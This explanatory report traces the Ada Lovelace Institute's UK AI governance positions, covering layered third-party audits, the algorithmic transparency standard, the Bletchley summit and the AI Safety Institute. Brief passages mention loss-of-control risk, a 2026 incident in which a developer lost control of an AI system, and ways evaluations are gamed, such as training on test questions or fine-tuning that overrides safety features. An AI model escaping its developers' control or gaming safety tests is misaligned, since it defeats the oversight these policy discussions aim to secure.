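The Ada Lovelace Institute listed nine ways to improve how the public sector governed foundation models:

- review and update guidance regularly
- write public standards into procurement requirements and contracts
- require that data used for foundation model applications stays in the UK
- mandate independent third-party audits
- involve the public, for example through citizens' assemblies
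- pilot new uses before rolling them out
- train the staff who develop, oversee or use the models
- keep monitoring applications after launch
- continue to introduce the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template on which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools.

The heading on data was stricter than the explanation under it, where the institute suggested only that the government could encourage cloud providers to build more data centres in the UK for data that could not legally leave the country.

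### How the audits would work

The most demanding of the nine measures was third-party audit, in which a body independent of both developer and user examines a system. Jones wanted it to cover tools that public bodies built as well as those they bought. The method came from *Auditing large language models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023), which proposed auditing in three layers.

For the benefits chatbot, a governance audit would examine the company that developed the underlying model. Auditors would check who was responsible for what, how the company managed quality and risk, and whether it had kept proper records of training and testing. They would need extensive access to the company's staff and internal documents.

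A model audit would test the model itself before anyone built a product on it. Mökander and colleagues suggested assessing its performance, robustness (how well it handles unexpected inputs), truthfulness and information security (how hard it is to extract training data). Auditors would need access to the model and its training data.

An application audit would examine the council's chatbot. Auditors would check that its purpose was lawful and consistent with the uses the model's developer allowed, then assess its effects on residents before and after launch. They could often do this using only public information and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

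Each layer can catch problems that the others miss. Auditors could test the model with TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions across 38 subject areas, but a high score would not show that the model knew the rules on benefits. Application auditors could ask the chatbot about those rules directly. They would find it much harder to discover whether the training data contained people's private records.

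The institute wanted every foundation model system used in government to be audited. Mökander and colleagues wanted governance and model audits to be compulsory for all providers of large language models, but application audits to be compulsory only in selected cases. The institute's approach makes sense for something like a benefits chatbot, since an application audit is the most likely to reveal wrong advice.

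Access to the models would be harder to get. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of GPT-4, and a governance audit would require much more information than that. Jones proposed making audits a condition of government contracts, which would give companies a financial reason to cooperate. This might work well with a supplier that depends on government business, but less well with a large US developer.

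Cooperation could also make auditors less independent. Mökander and colleagues wanted auditors to work closely with developers and did not say who should carry out the audits. Jones warned that without agreed standards an auditor might advise the company it was supposed to examine. Jones suggested certifying auditors and setting up a board to oversee them.

Jones accepted that even a good audit could miss risks, partly because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to measure. An audit also could not settle political questions. For example, auditors might find that a new system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused fewer people overall but more from a particular group. The decision to use it would still depend on values, and Jones wanted the public to deliberate on such questions. Jones replied to concerns about cost by saying that audits could save companies money by preventing accidents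 and misuse.

The last objection was that audits would slow the government down. Jones thought some delay was desirable, but also suggested waiving the requirement for proofs of concept and limited pilots that had their own risk assessment, a clear scope and a timeline. The institute left this exemption out of the briefing, which called for audits of all foundation models used in the public sector. The exemption would have made a large difference in October 2023, because almost everything the government had authorised was a demonstration, prototype or proof of concept, and few of those projects would have needed an audit. Informal use of ChatGPT would probably have gone unaudited too, since it did not involve a government contract.

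### Public-sector AI since 2023

Of the nine measures, the transparency standard has the clearest record of progress. The UK government introduced it in 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The requirement took effect in 2025 for departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers. By April 2026 public bodies had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a later private collection, contains 136 records from 73 bodies.

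The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* claimed that the records gave "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. That was an overstatement, because officials had told departments to publish records by the end of 2025 only for tools identified by March 2025, and the deadline did not apply to arm's-length bodies. Councils and other public bodies outside central government do not have to publish records, and some information is exempt, such as information that could prejudice law enforcement.

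It is also hard to tell from the records how common foundation models are, because the standard covers algorithms of every kind. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives examples that include a weather-forecasting supercomputer and a tool that helps inspectors choose which MOT garages to visit. Another example is a Foreign Office tool that, like the first pilots Jones recommended, points people towards help. It suggests guidance and services to British nationals abroad so that they do not have to phone a consulate.

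Official guidance has moved closer to the institute's test. The government's AI Playbook, published in February 2025, tells departments to use the right tool for the job. Public First, a research company, found that many departments and councils were trying out AI for tasks such as policy analysis and sorting service requests, but that uptake often fell short of the government's ambitions.

The government does not appear to have made third-party audits compulsory. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated regulation. It also criticised the fact that powerful developers could pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A governance or model audit would have made it easier to see when the developer was at fault. The same year, campaigners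 complained in the Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that AI systems bought by departments received too little scrutiny.

The institute has continued to question the benefits. Its later post *AI in the public sector* separated claims that AI would make services more efficient from claims that it would make them better. In May 2026 it published *Measuring up*, a briefing on the evidence for productivity gains. Markson (2026) reported in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that most studies measured savings of time or money but not whether services improved. Many estimates also failed to account properly for the technology's lifetime cost. Sumedha Deshmukh, the briefing's lead author, said the evidence was "much more mixed" than the headline figures suggested.

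The stakes had risen since 2023. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* noted that the government had promised a "step change" in investment in its 2025 Spending Review. The institute wanted researchers to track error rates, user satisfaction and equal access alongside time and cost. For a benefits chatbot, that would mean counting the people who missed out on money because of a wrong answer, as well as the hours advisers saved.

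## What position did it take around the Bletchley summit?

On 18 July 2023, the day after it published the explainer, the institute responded to the government's March white paper with *Regulating AI in the UK*, which contains 18 recommendations for ministers and the Taskforce. Most of the institute's criticism of the Bletchley summit that autumn follows from these recommendations. The report draws on desk research, two expert roundtables, a legal analysis by the law firm AWO and a national survey in which 62% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI.

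### Three tests for the white paper

The white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest decisions. The institute judged this plan by its coverage, capability and urgency.

Regulation had gaps where no regulator was clearly responsible. Nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment, for example, and government departments often administered benefits or looked for tax fraud without direct regulation. Businesses would be able to take questions to a new advisory service, but people harmed by AI had no equivalent. The institute proposed a pilot AI ombudsman to help them, perhaps linked to a "backstop regulator" that would enforce the principles in unregulated sectors.

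The institute used "capability" to mean the powers, money and skills of the people who would enforce the principles. The white paper envisaged later giving regulators a legal duty to "have regard" to the principles. A regulator could meet that duty by telling the government it had considered them, so the institute also wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament.

Regulators also tend to look at a product only once it is on sale or in use, and may then struggle to reach the developer of the foundation model it is built on. The institute therefore suggested giving regulators ex ante powers to set safety requirements for developers before release. It also wanted clearer liability law, because market pressures can push legal risk down the supply chain to smaller companies. Britain had a particular interest in preventing this because its AI companies are stronger in applications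 than in model development.

The government expected to take at least a year to put the first version of its framework in place, while companies were already building foundation models into everyday products. The institute asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time for legislation and to begin introducing mandatory reporting for developers. Developers would give notice of large training runs, provide access to training data, and share the results of their own audits. Jones had proposed a voluntary version of the training-run notice in the monitoring report. The institute accepted voluntary agreements as a start but wanted legislation to follow. It also wanted the reporting requirement to cover all powerful foundation models available in the UK, because nobody could say exactly which ones were "frontier" models.

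The institute's recommendations were firmer on reporting than on control. It asked the government only to "explore" powers to set safety requirements for developers, and it did not ask for a power to stop a model's release until ten months later.

### The data protection bill

The first of the 18 recommendations was to rethink parts of the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which was then before Parliament. The bill would have limited most record-keeping and other accountability duties to "high-risk" uses of personal data. It would also have relaxed the rules on automated decisions and reduced the data protection regulator's freedom to issue guidance independently of ministers. The Ada Lovelace Institute called this "a serious misstep" at a time when powerful AI was becoming widely available. With fewer records, people rejected by an automated system would find it harder to learn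 why.

The bill lapsed in May 2024, when the government called a general election before Parliament had passed it. Its replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, left out the cuts to the accountability duties. The act kept a more permissive approach to automated decisions, although organisations must offer safeguards such as human review. The institute therefore avoided one of the changes it had opposed, but mainly because of the election.

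The institute also saw the bill as a threat to Britain's international standing. It argued that international agreements were unlikely to make AI safer without domestic laws that shaped developers' behaviour, and that the UK's credibility as a leader therefore depended on regulation at home. This underestimated what Britain could achieve diplomatically, since 28 countries reached an agreement at the summit even though Britain had no AI law. The point about developers' behaviour held up better, as the 2024 dispute over access to models showed.

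### What happened at Bletchley

Rishi Sunak's government held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Tech Monitor had reported that it would focus on two dangers from frontier AI: criminals using it for biological or cyber attacks, and humans losing control of systems that did not share their values. Guests included governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. China attended, after debate about whether it should.

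On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) noted that the signatories included India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria as well as the richer Western democracies. The countries resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They also affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing problems such as bias and privacy, but left these largely to other forums.

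A smaller group met on the second day to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in this group. The participants made a non-binding agreement that governments should have a role in testing advanced models. The UK government also announced that the Taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body for research and testing.

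The Ada Lovelace Institute attended the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists it among the confirmed attendees, and it signed a joint statement on the first day as one of the civil society participants.

### The institute's criticism

The institute had been pressing for a wider agenda since the July briefing. On 7 September, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted the harms of AI into accidents, misuse, harms from the way companies produce AI, and structural harms such as the concentration of economic power. They thought a summit on "AI safety" could reasonably cover all four, and that concentrating on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing AI system outside international governance. They also pointed out that capability alone is a poor guide to risk, because an older system can cause unexpected harm when used in a new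 setting.

Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, later told Tech Monitor that the government had narrowed the summit's remit too far. Francine Bennett, the interim director, had called its focus "a bit too narrow" at a Chatham House event a week before the summit. An audience member there asked her what AI's one big risk was, comparable to plane crashes in aviation. Bennett replied that even cars do not have one, because people want them not to crash but also want low emissions, good seatbelts and rules on parking.

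*Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing for the week of the summit, compared AI with medicine, food, transport and energy. Regulators in all these sectors have legal powers, and none of them treats voluntary standards as sufficient. Drug companies, for example, must provide evidence that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it. The institute welcomed the government's published safety practices for AI developers but did not accept them as a substitute for law.

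It also compared the Taskforce's budget with those of existing regulators. The Civil Aviation Authority had about £140 million a year and 1,270 staff, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about £154 million a year and 1,100 staff. The Taskforce had a one-off £100 million for 18 months. These figures show the scale on which Britain regulates important industries, but they are a weak guide to the cost of regulating AI. Ofcom's budget pays for regulating broadcasting, telephones and post, and many of the bodies that would deal with AI already had their own budgets.

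During the week of the summit, Birtwistle objected to the government's repeated statement that it would not "rush to regulate". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said governments already had more than a decade of research on the effects of AI and did not need better evidence to justify regulation. Until there were laws, he wanted companies to make detailed public commitments on every kind of harm.

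### The civil society communiqué

Twelve participants signed the joint statement of 1 November, which the institute published as its *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven were organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. The other five were individuals: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa T. Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake.

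The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones where necessary. The new laws would require independent testing throughout a system's development and use, make companies legally liable for harm, and let regulators impose penalties. The signatories wanted any new international or national institute to study AI where people use it, including whether AI is suitable for the job at all. Its research should be independent of industry, on terms that regulators and researchers set. They also asked governments not to wait for the institute's findings before requiring basic transparency and testing.

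The signatories also objected that the summit treated a narrow section of the AI industry as the main authority on AI risks, which they thought would give technology companies more power and lead to unsuitable rules. The government had invited only a small part of civil society, and the signatories wanted more people from outside the Global North.

The official list for Bletchley included sources of expertise outside industry, among them the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several universities. But attending did not give these groups a say in the summit's agenda, and only governments and companies were parties to the testing agreement. The signatories, based in the UK and the US, admitted that they could not speak for everyone affected by AI either.

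### The case for a narrow summit

The UK government put frontier models first because their possible harms were severe and developers were improving them quickly, but it did not claim that they were the only source of harm. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, and said the summit would also consider some narrow systems. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak cited intelligence warnings about AI-assisted weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK’s Plans*, he called a complete loss of control of AI an extreme and very unlikely case, and told people not to lose sleep over it.

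Some researchers outside government agreed with this choice. Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the Science Media Centre that two days could not cover every safety issue. She thought the organisers were right to choose problems that had emerged suddenly and needed international action, and said governments could not wait for harms on this scale to occur before dealing with them. But she shared the institute's concern about the government's shift from talking about foundation models to talking about frontier models, which she thought would make it harder to regulate models already in use.

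At Chatham House, Katie O'Donovan of Google argued that British regulators were already working on the AI in consumer products. Bennett thought they probably lacked the capacity to do it properly.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, was more positive about the outcome. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he called the Declaration an important step because it showed international agreement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. He also welcomed its statement that developers of these systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Four national academies, including the Royal Society and the British Academy, took a middle position in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, calling for systems to deal with both the immediate effects of AI and longer-term concerns about existential risk.

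Wendy Hall, the institute's former chair, and her co-author Ben Hawes also saw merit on both sides. They thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had influenced the summit's focus, since these companies had played down known harms before. But no other forum seemed about to organise international work on long-term risks, and they saw no clear sign that the summit had held back work on near-term risks. They found it harder to answer the complaint that civil society groups were missing.

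There was good reason to devote a two-day international meeting to dangers that no country could manage alone. Britain did not need China's agreement to stop a council's software from discriminating against benefit claimants. This weakens the institute's criticism of the summit's agenda but strengthens its criticism of domestic policy, because the government was also declining to legislate at home.

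### Did the institute reject concern about extreme risks?

The institute was sceptical about extreme risks but did not dismiss them in its texts. Davies and Birtwistle described them as "speculative", and in *Mission critical* the institute called them "hypothetical" and said that harms from technologies that did not yet exist were difficult or impossible to prove. Yet it included them among the harms that AI safety could reasonably cover. Davies and Birtwistle also welcomed public investment in understanding the most advanced systems. The institute objected to giving extreme risks priority over harms for which there was already evidence.

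It also argued that governments did not have to choose, because the same measures would often help with both. Bennett told the Chatham House audience that she and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had just described the dangers of frontier AI, probably wanted many of the same outcomes. Bengio wanted independent auditors, stronger regulators and registration of the largest models, which resemble the institute's proposals. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed the communiqué.

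The two kinds of work overlap only partly. Pre-release testing could reveal both a biased model and one that helps to make weapons, but an ombudsman would do little about weapons. Bengio also wanted governments to be able to delay a purchase of 20,000 AI chips for closer scrutiny, which would not help a job applicant facing a biased recruitment tool. Both kinds of work compete for the same specialists and parliamentary time, so someone still has to set priorities.

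The word "speculative" is also out of date. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a developer did lose control of AI, although the incident fell far short of a catastrophe. The incident supports the government's decision in 2023 to take the risk seriously. Given the gap in UK incident reporting, it also supports the institute's demand for binding rules.

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

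The Ada Lovelace Institute's demands became firmer once it could judge the new testing system. *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, cited press reports that three of the four main developers had not given the AI Safety Institute the early access it had requested. Even with access, testers could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers, without seeing the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for legal powers to compel access and to block the release of models or products that appeared too unsafe. It expected an effective system to cost more than £100 million a year, which the government might have to recover partly through fees on industry.

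It took part in the next summit, in Seoul later that month, and published the research behind these proposals in July. *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a review of the literature on evaluations (tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and effects) and on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. Sixteen interviews can show what kinds of problems evaluators face, but not how common each one is.

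The institute's main finding was that evaluations are useful but cannot by themselves establish that a model is safe. A developer can train a model on the test questions or choose only the tests it expects the model to pass. Results for one version may not apply to the next, because even small changes can alter a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning can override its safety features. Laboratory tests also reveal little about what happens when, say, a doctor relies too heavily on a model's answers. The institute wanted governments to combine evaluations with incident reporting and monitoring after release, and to help regulators develop tests for particular uses.

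This finding complicates the proposal to block releases. The institute ranked three uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks for policymaking came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and mandatory testing before release last. A regulator with the power to block a model would therefore have had to rely on evaluations for the purpose they suited least. The institute argued in *Safety first?* that the power itself would lead to better tests, as it had in other sectors, because companies would have to meet regulators' standards. That is plausible in the long term, but early decisions would still have rested on weak evidence.

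The AI Safety Institute kept its focus on severe risks. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, described tests of publicly available models in four areas: cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Birtwistle said he was deeply concerned that the new remit explicitly excluded bias. The change took the body further from the broad idea of safety that the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted at Bletchley.

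Public support for legislation grew in the meantime. In a survey the institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from 2023. By May 2026, the government had still not introduced its promised rules. That month, Think Digital Partners reported, the institute warned that many approaches to governing AI relied on organisations assessing themselves and choosing what to disclose.
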